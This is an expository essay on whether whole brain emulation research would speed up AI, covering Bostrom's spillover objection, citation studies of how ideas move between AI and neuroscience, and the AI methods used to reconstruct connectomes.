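# The reversed flow of ideas from AI to neuroscience, and whether brain research can still speed up AI

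## Why brain research was expected to speed up AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and use both to build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A good enough model of a human brain would be a machine intelligence that thinks like a person. Nobody has built one, but some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that emulation would be a safer way to reach it than programming or training a machine mind from scratch.

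An old objection to this hope is that, long before anyone completes an emulation, AI developers would learn from the research how parts of the brain work and could use that knowledge to build powerful AI sooner, without copying any person. This would be a spillover, a gain in AI capabilities from research done for another purpose. The objection dates from a time when the brain looked like an obvious place to find better AI methods. Since then, deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, has become the leading approach to AI, and neuroscientists now borrow heavily from it. Whether the objection still holds depends on which of its steps this change affects.

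### What an emulation is and what it requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs, and an emulation does so by running the same internal causal process. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

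Size does not turn a simulation into an emulation either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model of all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they had to guess at the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

Emulation research needs recordings of what neurons do in a living brain. Researchers make these with electrodes or with microscopes that film cells carrying a fluorescent marker of activity. They use some of the recordings to set a model's parameters and hold back others to test it. Because passive recording shows only correlations, they can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest respond, which reveals causes.

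To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses (junctions) between them. It shows which cells connect, but gives little information about the molecules that determine how strongly a given synapse acts.

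The remaining capability is modelling, in which researchers represent each neuron as a set of equations. These may be a simple rule for adding up inputs and firing at a threshold, or a detailed account of the channels in the cell's membrane. Researchers take the connections from the connectome and the values from the recordings. They can then check whether the model predicts activity that was not used to build it, and whether it produces the right behaviour in a virtual or robotic body. It remains an open question whether a faithful model needs only neurons and synapses, or also hormones, non-neuronal cells and individual proteins.

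Researchers have complete connectomes of a roundworm and of several adult fruit flies, and they can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet records individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. Schons, writing after the 2025 report, finds no existing model with all the components he thinks a brain emulation needs. For example, a fruit fly model from 2024 reproduces feeding and grooming, but only with most of the virtual brain silenced. He expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years and a human one probably within a few decades.

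### The hope for a safer route

The argument that emulation would be safer is older than most of this technology. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Anna Salamon reported an informal poll from the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks. A poll of people who chose to attend such a workshop is weak evidence that they were right, but it shows how natural the idea seemed.

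Much of the appeal of whole brain emulation is that human minds are familiar. An emulation would start with a human being's motives, or something near them, whereas an artificial mind could have almost any goals. People also know from long experience what human minds can and cannot do, so they could prepare institutions and safeguards in advance. Emulations could also do safety research quickly. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calculates that a project with a four-year lead, about what the United States had in building the atomic bomb, would have four thousand years of working time before its rivals caught up if it ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed.

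*Whole brain emulation*, an undated profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the world should get some warning before researchers emulate a person, because they will very likely emulate a roundworm first.

Each of these advantages has a weak point. Humans can be selfish and cruel, and a person copied into a computer, sped up and offered enormous power might not stay the same person. Ordinary AI would also still arrive after emulation, so Bostrom, who examined the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counted two dangerous transitions. If the arrival of emulation carries a probability p₁ of catastrophe, and the later arrival of AI carries p₂, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. With invented figures of a 30% risk if AI comes first and a 10% risk from emulation, putting emulation first lowers the total risk only if it brings the risk of the later AI transition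 below about 22%.

Interest in the plan revived when many people began to expect AGI soon. In May 2023, about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could achieve emulation soon enough to matter. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records the hope that software based directly on human brains would share human values. Schons took up the subject mainly to limit the harms of advanced AI, but is now less certain of that motive because AI has progressed so fast.

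### Bostrom's objection

The best-known statement of the spillover objection is also Bostrom's. In *Superintelligence*, he judged it fairly likely that AI would arrive before emulation even if emulation research went quickly, because developers could build neuromorphic AI out of partial emulations. Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without being a copy of any brain. Neuromorphic hardware is a separate term for computer chips with a brain-like design. A partial emulation is a program that reproduces some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole brain, or the knowledge needed to write such a program. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) treats neuromorphic AI as a separate path to human-level AI, alongside emulation and AI built from the ground up.

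Bostrom made this point for a general audience in September 2014, in The Conversation article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He expected a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, to come before a faithful one. Before researchers achieved even a crude emulation, he wrote, their efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". Programmers had already learned a few principles from the brain: it is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement and it handles perception in a hierarchy. He thought there might be only a few more to find, and that a programmer who knew them could ignore the messy biology.

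Bostrom argued that neuromorphic AI would be less safe in expectation than purely artificial AI, mainly because engineers can imitate what they don't understand. Just as a student can copy an exam answer without understanding the subject, engineers might assemble a mind from borrowed parts without knowing how the whole works or what it will do. Emulation also relies on copying, but it copies human motives too. Neuromorphic AI would not have those motives by default, and its strengths and weaknesses need not resemble a person's, so experience with people would be a poor guide to it. Bostrom granted that some neuromorphic designs would be safer than some purely artificial ones.

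That ranking is now partly out of date. He preferred a mathematical approach, whose developers could prove theorems about how their system would behave. The same article in The Conversation rated brute computing force as undesirable because, like neuromorphic AI, it can succeed without full understanding. Deep learning is closer to brute force than to mathematics, since developers train networks with enormous computation and only partly understand the result. A neuromorphic system might therefore be no more opaque than the AI it displaced. The comparison with emulation still holds, because deep learning does not copy anyone's motives either. But the objection that brain research would steer AI towards an unusually dangerous design is now much weaker, while the objection that it would bring powerful AI sooner is as strong as before.

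After the Singularity Summit of 2011, the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop on whether to accelerate emulation technology. The group's best guess was that humanity should not, according to its report, which is quoted in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?* The tie-breaking consideration was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence forward. The group reached this view through an exercise in pooling expert opinion, and acknowledged in the report that the exercise's design had many shortcomings.

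Bostrom was less categorical. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a summary written for a reading group, reports that he found emulation more attractive for people who doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, who worry little about neuromorphic AI, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The timing matters because a push for emulation changes which arrives first only if the two are close.

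### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its setting, the objection is a chain of four claims:

1. Emulation research yields partial understanding of the brain before it yields an emulation.
2. AI developers can turn that understanding into working methods.
3. Those methods add something that AI lacks.
4. Developers adopt them before emulation arrives.

Step 1 looks the safest, although emulation is attractive partly because one can copy a thing without understanding it. 80,000 Hours accordingly expects scanning and computing to hold the project back more than any lack of neuroscience. But it also expects the data to produce insight along the way, and the present state of the field supports this. Researchers do not know which biological details a model needs. To find out, they have to vary the details in small animals and see what stops working, which also teaches them how brains work.

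How much AI developers learn from brain emulation research may depend on which capability is funded. Salamon named computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the main inputs to emulation, and warned that all three also speed up brain-like AI. Bostrom thought scanning was a better choice than modelling for anyone who wanted emulation without advancing AI. Salamon, however, considered computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck, which would mean that the field most in need of support was also the most useful to AI developers. The picture in 2025 was more favourable. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a shortage of data as the main limit on models, though they add that nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure.

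People disagreed about step 2 from the start. One participant in the online discussion of the 2011 workshop did not see why neuromorphic AI should come before emulation, arguing that a working model of a neuron is only a component and that going from neurons to a mind might be as hard as going from transistors to one. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a worked example of how to combine them, and that researchers should be able to work out its simpler subsystems first. A partial emulation could therefore be useful, but only if a subsystem still does something valuable outside the brain it came from.

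Step 3 depends on the state of AI as much as on the brain. A principle of learning that would have transformed AI in 2014 does not help developers who have since found it, or an adequate substitute, on their own.

The importance of step 4 has also changed. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, which left AI developers plenty of time to adopt whatever the research turned up. Faster AI progress makes it even more likely that AI will come first, but it also leaves less AI development for emulation research to speed up. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (Thiergart, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue about a plan to emulate human brains before 2040, lists the technology that emulation shares with neuromorphic AI as a possible risk, but adds that short AI timelines may have made the argument moot. Foresight Institute noted in its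 report on the 2023 workshop that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would boost AGI without helping safety. A 2026 argument still holds that emulation research does net harm.

### The reversed flow

The four steps assume that useful ideas travel from brain research to AI. "Reversed flow" means movement from AI to neuroscience, which takes three forms. AI provides tools, such as software that traces neurons through stacks of images. It also provides models, which researchers make by training an artificial network on a task such as recognising objects, and then compare its internal activity with a brain's. Finally, AI provides hypotheses, because an algorithm that researchers invented for AI might also explain what some part of the brain does.

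Brain mapping has already become much cheaper, which Zanichelli and colleagues credit to AI-driven reconstruction and faster electron microscopes. They estimate that the original roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

This flow of ideas from AI to neuroscience is relevant mainly to steps 2 and 3. If neuroscientists need AI to make sense of their own data, brain data may be a poor source of ready-made methods, which counts against step 2. If the best available models of a brain area are networks that engineers had already built for other purposes, then AI already has whatever those models capture about the brain, which counts against step 3. Neither inference is conclusive. A network may match one aspect of a brain area but lack the mechanism AI developers most want.

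The reversed flow of ideas does not change step 1. Emulation research can still produce partial understanding of the brain before it produces an emulation, and better tools should make that happen sooner. Cheaper connectomes would lower costs for everyone who wants to learn from them, including AI developers.

A count of borrowed ideas also doesn't measure their importance. Even if neuroscience took fifty ideas from AI for every one that AI took from neuroscience, a single discovery about the brain could matter more than all the rest. The obvious candidate is the learning algorithm of the cortex, the still unknown rules by which the brain's outer layer changes with experience and works out new things. A long period without large benefits to AI suggests that they are rare, but it gives little indication of how large the next one would be.

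## Which way ideas have moved between the two fields

If the flow of ideas has reversed, AI researchers now take less from brain research than they once did, and neuroscientists take more from AI. Citations offer a rough test of both changes, since researchers usually cite the work they build on. The histories of particular inventions can show what a borrowed idea contributed.

### What AI researchers cite

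In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced AI research from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scientific papers and their references. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary of the project headed *evolution of AI*, Frank and colleagues also list a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". Psychology is related to neuroscience but distinct from it, so this only indirectly supports the claim that AI now takes fewer ideas from neuroscience. The study does not support the claim that neuroscience now takes more ideas from AI, because other fields' citations of AI did not keep pace with AI's growing output.

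A similar trend appears in natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and Abdalla, 2023) analysed about 77,000 papers from this branch and the 3.1 million citations in them. An index that is higher when papers spread their citations over more fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record, although most other fields did not become more inward-looking. Less than 3% of the citations went to psychology.

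*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), which covers the years up to 2024, compares actual citations with the number expected if authors chose papers evenly from all the communities in the study. In 2022–2024, researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cited their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as that baseline. Nearly all citation between communities fell well below it, and language and vision were the most isolated pair. Yet in those same years vision researchers were adopting the transformer, a network design from language processing. A low citation rate between AI and neuroscience therefore does not prove that no ideas move between them.

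The separation also began long before the recent success of deep learning, though that success may have prolonged it. According to *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012), AI became a specialty with its own citation pattern between 1986 and 1988. The journal *Cognitive Science*, which at first brought together computer science, psychology and linguistics, settled within psychology.

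### AI research inside neuroscience

Paper counts from neuroscience journals bear on the second half of the claim. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) covers papers published in 421 of these journals between 1970 and 2019 that had at least ten references and ten citations. A search of titles and abstracts for AI terms found 26,374 AI papers and left 829,317 others. AI papers made up 3% of the total over the whole period, but their share grew very fast from 2007 and reached about 10% by the end.

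The team then ranked the disciplines that each group of papers cited, and the disciplines that cited each group soon afterwards. Papers without AI terms mainly cited biomedical and clinical fields. The AI papers drew on computer science, engineering, physics and statistics, which became their main influences from the 1990s onwards. Physiology, one of the founding disciplines of neuroscience, fell from its high rank among the AI papers' references after 2000. Neuroscience was therefore importing technical ideas, as a reversal requires. But researchers in the same technical fields also cited the AI papers unusually often, so some of this work reaches computer science, though citation counts cannot show whether it passes on any knowledge of brains.

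On a broader measure, the two groups cited steadily more similar sets of disciplines. The people and journals did not mix as much. Of the 421 journals, 23 specialist ones published 32.7% of the AI papers. About 5,400 scientists had written on AI in at least half their papers. Most came from computer science and engineering, and fewer than half of those the team traced had published in a core neuroscience discipline. Authors with any AI papers wrote with other neuroscientists less often than expected by chance, and the gap widened until about 2015, then began to narrow.

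Part of this separation comes from how databases label journals. The journal with the highest share of AI papers was *Evolutionary Intelligence*, which covers a family of optimisation methods. Another journal, *Neurocomputing*, is classified as computer science in one database and as both computer science and neuroscience in another. A paper about training networks in such a journal is AI research with a neuroscience label, so it is not evidence that neuroscientists borrowed anything.

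In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) used almost the same collection to see how far AI spread within neuroscience. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and a second program used those lists to place papers with similar vocabulary close together on a flat map. AI papers appear in all nine of the map's clusters, but 59% are in four clusters that deal with the mathematics of neural networks and with neurological and psychiatric disorders.

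Fontaine measured how widely other neuroscientists took up each paper with a quantity from physics, the radius of gyration. If the papers that cite a given paper lie at distances d from it on the map, and the farthest paper of all lies at distance D, the score is

√(average of d²) / D.

A paper cited twice, from distances 3 and 4 on a map where D is 10, scores about 0.35. A score near 1 would mean that researchers at the far end of the field had cited the paper. Since the 1990s, AI papers have mostly scored lower than others. Their average fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, even though deep learning was spreading through the rest of science at the time.

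Fontaine also mapped which topics occur together in papers, and measured how close AI topics lie to the dense centre of each cluster's network, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average closeness fell from 1 in 1983 to 0.34 in 2020 in the cluster on the mathematics of neural networks, and from 0.57 to 0.20 in the cluster on brain networks and neurological disorders. Fontaine concludes that neuroscientists can apply AI almost anywhere, but that it has not given most of the field new concepts. If so, neuroscience has mainly taken tools from AI.

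This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. The flat map is a crude summary, preserving on average only 10.8% of a paper's 100 nearest neighbours from the full list of numbers. And new AI terms naturally enter a network of topics at its edge, which lowers the average even if the older terms remain central.

Both French studies also stop before the arrival of large language models, and the newer counts provide weaker evidence. *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025), a conference poster, covers about 50,000 papers that a language model sorted by topic. Between 2015 and 2022, AI work grew by 12% a year in computational neuroscience, 18% in neuroinformatics and 10% in brain imaging. It levelled off after 2013 in cognitive and behavioural neuroscience, where new hypotheses about thinking or learning would be most likely to appear. According to the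 Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output by country, the number of articles combining AI and neuroscience grew by 57% in the United States, 144% in China and 254% in India between 2019 and 2024. An article that uses AI to sort brain scans counts the same in these totals as one that proposes a new theory of memory.

### What citations leave out

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that AI designers have often borrowed from neuroscience, sometimes without acknowledging it. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company that built several of the systems they discuss, so they were well placed to know what the designers had in mind. But all four also had university affiliations in neuroscience or psychology, which gave them a stake in the claim.

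Older influences on AI are especially easy to miss. Few people who train a neural network today cite the work from the 1940s that introduced the idea. The problem may be worst in research funded by Big Tech. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that these papers are more insular than others and cite recent work more heavily.

Commercial secrecy leaves another gap. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* describes industrial laboratories overtaking universities as the central hubs of AI research, and companies now keep many details of their leading models secret. Unpublished methods have no reference lists, so outsiders cannot count any companies that have found something useful in neuroscience, or any that have searched and found nothing.

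A single citation can also matter more than thousands of others. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay on the history of the two fields, gives the example of John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC computer's design. The report's only citation is to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on networks of idealised neurons.

### Gershman's "innocent eye"

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024), who works in psychology and brain science at Harvard, re-examined the experiments behind the best-known examples of brain research helping AI. Gershman concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction", from AI to neuroscience.

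The argument starts from the premise that most AI researchers who look to biology want general principles of computation, not anatomical detail. Scientists can't find such principles just by looking at recordings, because no "innocent eye" can see structure without knowing what kind to look for. Software that searches for patterns doesn't solve this problem, since someone must still choose what it searches for and interpret what it finds. The theories researchers bring to the data therefore limit what they can discover.

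In Gershman's examples, neuroscientists took their ideas from outside biology. The idea that the senses compress their input came from Claude Shannon's information theory, and the account of how the visual system handles coarse and fine detail came from Fourier analysis. Models of memory as stable states of a network came from statistical mechanics, and models of perceptual decisions came from statistics.

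Gershman agrees that biological inspiration has to be loose, because nobody could transfer every detail of a brain into a program and nobody should want to. But he argues that such loose inspiration hardly means anything. A designer still has to decide which details to keep, and needs a computational theory to do so.

The examples show that neuroscience takes its theories from other fields, but not that AI is the main source, because information theory, Fourier analysis and statistical mechanics are not AI. The innocent-eye argument does apply directly to emulation research, though. A complete connectome would not include an explanation of the principle by which the circuit works, so an AI developer could not simply derive a method from it. That counts against step 2 of the spillover objection, in which developers turn partial understanding of the brain into working methods.

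The flow of ideas from AI to neuroscience does not permanently count against brain research as a way to speed up AI. Gershman describes a lack of theories as the obstacle to learning from brain data. If that is right, the reversed flow should make the same data more useful, because AI research has added many theories.

### Convolutional networks

Enthusiasts for brain-inspired AI most often cite the convolutional network, for many years the standard design for recognising images. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Each of the neurons they called simple cells had a receptive field, a small region of the visual field in which light in one part excited the cell and light in a neighbouring part inhibited it. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered artificial network based on this work. In 1989 Yann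 LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical convolutional network, which read handwritten digits.

A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole image. If x is the image and w the filter, the output at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over the positions (a, b) within the filter. The weights w do not depend on i or j, so every artificial cell in the layer has the same receptive field, shifted to a different place. This saves an enormous amount of learning. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with filters of 5 by 5, a separate filter at each position would need about 250,000 weights, and a shared one needs 25.

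The cells Hubel and Wiesel found varied. Gershman points out that their 1959 paper describes some receptive fields with long, narrow centres, others with broad ones, and some with inhibitory regions of unequal size. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide spread given that the sharpest part of human vision covers about one degree. In one set of recordings, 36 cells responded to only one eye and nine responded to either. In 1974 they reported that receptive fields also grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze. The assumption that made convolutional networks practical, that one filter can be used across the whole image, therefore conflicted with the evidence from the start.

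This is good evidence that the decisive saving came from engineering, but it does not show that engineers would have thought of small local filters in successive layers without Hubel and Wiesel. Hassabis and colleagues credit Hubel and Wiesel's cat recordings with those features and with pooling, in which a unit keeps only the strongest response from a group of neighbours. Gershman does not dispute that studies of vision inspired the design.

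The spillover objection depends on what kind of knowledge helped, because emulation research aims at exact descriptions. Fukushima needed a simplified sketch of the visual cortex, and a more exact description of how its cells differ would have given him reasons to avoid the step that worked.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has a similar founding story. One of its central methods is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error:

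δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a small fraction of δ to V(s), so it learns from the difference between one prediction and the next without waiting for the final outcome.

Hassabis and colleagues describe the origin of the method as "inextricably intertwined" with experiments on animals. They single out second-order conditioning. A dog first learns that a bell means food. The experimenter then shows it a light before the bell, without food, and the dog begins to respond to the light as well. The equation accounts for this because, at the step from light to bell, r is zero and V(light) starts at zero, but V(bell) is already positive. The error is therefore γV(bell), which is positive, so the value of the light goes up.

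Gershman tests the claim by comparing two of Sutton and Barto's own publications on conditioning, a major paper from 1981 and a book chapter from 1990. Both relied on largely the same animal data, but only the chapter uses the temporal-difference algorithm, whose logic Sutton had worked out in the meantime. If the data had pointed clearly to the algorithm, they should have found it in 1981. According to Gershman, they found it later because they had slowly clarified the engineering problem of what a program that learns from delayed reward has to compute. Once they had solved that problem, they could also explain the animal data better.

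The comparison is persuasive evidence that the data did not supply the answer, but the data may still have led Sutton and Barto to the question. They wanted to explain how animals learn as well as build machines that learn, so a puzzle such as second-order conditioning may have kept them working on predictions about predictions when a pure engineer would have moved on. Gershman allows for this by calling the inspiration real but weak.

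Whichever reading is right, the data came from watching behaviour. Researchers discovered second-order conditioning without recording from neurons or tracing synapses, and the evidence that dopamine neurons signal something like δ came later. The case gives little reason to expect that recording and mapping brains would produce the next such algorithm.

### Convergence as a weaker role for the brain

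Gershman proposes a more modest use for neuroscience, which he calls convergence. Engineers invent an algorithm for their own reasons, neuroscientists later find signs of it in the brain, and the match suggests that the engineers are on the right track, at least if they want human-like intelligence. A match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. It helps most when the usual performance tests don't distinguish between the candidate algorithms.

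His example is the apparent randomness of neural activity. Neurons respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus, and researchers have proposed several functions for this noise. One proposal, from Monte Carlo methods in statistics, is that the brain draws random samples to represent uncertainty. Another, from reinforcement learning, is that the noise makes an animal try new actions. Engineers had both ideas first, and researchers can check whether they apply to the brain.

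Hassabis and colleagues call nearly the same role validation, but expect more from it. They argue that if an algorithm performs disappointingly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, developers should redouble their efforts to make it work. Neuroscience could then speed up AI by showing companies where to spend their money, even if it contributed no new ideas. Citation counts probably wouldn't reflect this. For now such advice has limited force because, as Gershman also observes, AI developers usually have non-biological options that are more convenient and effective, though they use more energy. When Harvard set up an institute for natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the directors did not take up the suggestion.

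### The case for neuroscience

The movement of ideas from neuroscience to AI started earlier and includes more inventions. Hassabis and colleagues trace deep learning to McCulloch and Pitts, to Donald Hebb's 1949 account of learning through changes in synapses, and to the perceptron, a simple learning network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, later made networks with many layers trainable. Hassabis and colleagues add that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what it meant for the study of intelligence. Most AI researchers at the time were writing programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules.

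They also give more recent examples:

- **Dropout**, which switches off a random selection of units during training so that a network does not merely memorise its examples. They attribute it to the randomness of neural firing.
- **Experience replay**, which DeepMind used in a program that learned to play Atari games. The program stores past moves and learns from them again later. Hassabis and colleagues say that it came directly from a theory of how the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, replays recent events to the cortex during rest.
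- **External memory**, in which one part of a network controls and another part stores, as in psychologists' models of working memory.
- **Elastic weight consolidation**, a way to learn a new task without forgetting an old one.

The last of these comes closest to the kind of finding that emulation research might produce. Using microscopes that can film living synapses, neuroscientists saw that learning enlarges some of the tiny spines on which synapses sit, and that these spines persist while the animal learns other things. When researchers reversed the enlargement, the animals forgot. DeepMind's algorithm imitates this protection. After a network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

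loss on B + Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A and kᵢ is larger for the weights that mattered more to A. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value.

A finding about synapses apparently did help produce a working method here, so step 2 of the spillover objection is possible. It is less clear how much the method changed AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), who strongly advocate learning from the brain, report in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that most AI systems still do not learn from experience once training ends, despite active research on the problem.

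Their paper, which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, also contains the boldest version of the history. It traces the major leaps in AI to neuroscience: the perceptron to models of the neuron, convolutional networks to the visual cortex, and the transformer's attention mechanism to the way the cortex directs its limited resources to relevant input. They write that in each case engineers took a specific insight from a specific finding. Anthony Zador and another group had made a similar claim in 2023, which Gershman quotes: "Neuroscience has long been an essential driver of progress in artificial intelligence". The Transmitter judges that each field has benefited equally from the other.

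### Disagreements of fact and of definition

The two sides agree on most of the events, including that Hubel and Wiesel's work lies behind convolutional networks and that Sutton and Barto studied animal learning. Much of their disagreement is over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology and every other field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, so they consider temporal-difference learning a success for neuroscience. Gershman looks for a contribution from biology and finds very little. They also disagree about what counts as influence. The cognitive scientists who championed backpropagation moved between the fields, but they did not necessarily bring a fact about the brain with them.

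There is still a factual disagreement over whether particular findings led to particular algorithms. For convolutional networks, the 1959 data support the claim of Zador and colleagues about the local, layered design but contradict it about the shared filter. The link is more doubtful for attention. Hassabis and colleagues have a good case for earlier programs that processed an image in a series of glimpses and selected where to look next, as eyes do. But a standard transformer compares every word in a passage with every other word available to it, which takes more computation than processing them in turn. That is hard to describe as saving a scarce resource, although the network learns to give some words more weight than others.

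The dispute over dropout and experience replay is about what their inventors were thinking. Gershman closely examines only the other two of the four classic examples, yet his conclusion that ideas mostly moved from AI to neuroscience extends well beyond them. The testimony of Hassabis and colleagues is better evidence of DeepMind's motives than any citation count, but it cannot establish that engineers would have missed these methods without ideas from neuroscience.

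Even the favourable history gives limited support to the fear that emulation research will spill over into AI. Hassabis and colleagues say they want to learn the brain's goals and algorithms, and care less about how neurons physically carry them out. They contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to reproduce neural circuits in detail, which is much closer to emulation. Zador and colleagues expect more from such detail. They argue that the fruit fly connectome and probes that record from thousands of neurons at once make it possible for the first time to extract specific algorithms from neural circuits. That is a forecast about new kinds of data, so the history of the perceptron, the convolutional network and temporal-difference learning can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

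## How AI reconstructs brain wiring and reads recordings

Zador and colleagues base their forecast on connectomes and large recordings, and neuroscientists now need AI to obtain either. An electron microscope produces grey images of sliced tissue, and an electrode records a changing voltage. Neither directly shows which neuron is which, so software trained on labelled examples does most of the sorting of image regions and voltage spikes by neuron.

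### From a piece of tissue to a connectome

To map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers first have to photograph all of it at a resolution of roughly ten nanometres. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, a machine cuts the block into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on a flexible tape, which then passes through the microscope. In the other, the microscope scans the top of the uncut block, a blade removes the top layer, and the microscope scans the surface underneath. Either method produces about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of images per cubic millimetre.

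The next step is to align the images. The microscope photographs each slice as many small tiles, and slices can stretch or fold. Software joins the tiles, then shifts and warps each slice until its structures line up with those in the next. This produces a three-dimensional image made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels.

The next step, called segmentation, is to assign every voxel to a neuron. *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity* describes a common way to automate this. People paint the outlines of neurons in a few small samples, and engineers train a neural network on them to classify each voxel as boundary or interior. A second program fills in the regions between boundaries, and a third joins the resulting pieces into whole neurons.

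Other networks find the synapses. They learn from labelled examples what a synapse looks like, including the clusters of tiny sacs that hold chemical transmitters. Software then identifies the two neurons that meet at each synapse. Together, these pairs form a draft connectome, which people proofread against the images.

### How a flood-filling network traces a neuron

The boundary method has a built-in weakness. Its network learns to label single voxels correctly, and almost every voxel can be right while one small gap in a boundary joins two neurons. Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, replaced the separate steps with a single network that traces one neuron at a time:

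1. The program picks a starting voxel far from anything that resembles a boundary and marks it as part of the neuron.
2. The network receives a small window of the image, about a third of a micrometre across, and a mask, which records how likely each voxel in the window is to belong to this neuron. At first the mask contains only the starting voxel.
3. The network outputs a new probability for every voxel in the window, extending the mask towards the neuron's membrane. The program copies the result onto a larger canvas.
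4. The program checks the mask about 80 nanometres from the centre of the window in each of six directions. If it finds a voxel with a probability of at least 0.9, it adds that place to a queue.
5. The window moves to the next place in the queue, and the network runs again with the mask as it now stands. When the queue is empty, the program starts on another neuron.

During training, the network's error at each voxel is

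−m log v − (1 − m) log(1 − v),

where v is the probability it gave and m is the target, 0.95 inside the neuron and 0.05 outside. Because the window moves during training too, the network gets practice at continuing from its own imperfect masks. When it traces new tissue, the program adds a deliberate bias: after the first pass, if a voxel's probability has fallen below 0.5, later passes cannot raise it. The network may stop too early as a result, but it is less likely to leak into a neighbouring cell.

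Januszewski and colleagues tested the method on a cube of zebra finch brain about five micrometres wide, in which people had drawn lines along every neuron fragment. The network traced 98.5% of the line segments correctly and never joined separate neurons. The best rival, a boundary network followed by two further programs, traced 96.3% correctly and wrongly joined neurons along 1.7% of the segments. The new network used about 33 times as much computation as the rival's boundary network, partly because it processes the same voxels again for each nearby neuron.

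### Splits, merges and the effect of scale

Tracing programs make two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two neurons into one. Splits often occur where a branch is extremely thin, or where a program outlines an internal structure, such as a mitochondrion, as a separate object. Merges can occur where damage or a poor image hides the membrane between two cells. Merges take more work to repair than splits because a proofreader has to find where one neuron ends and the other begins, and until then every connection of the combined object is suspect.

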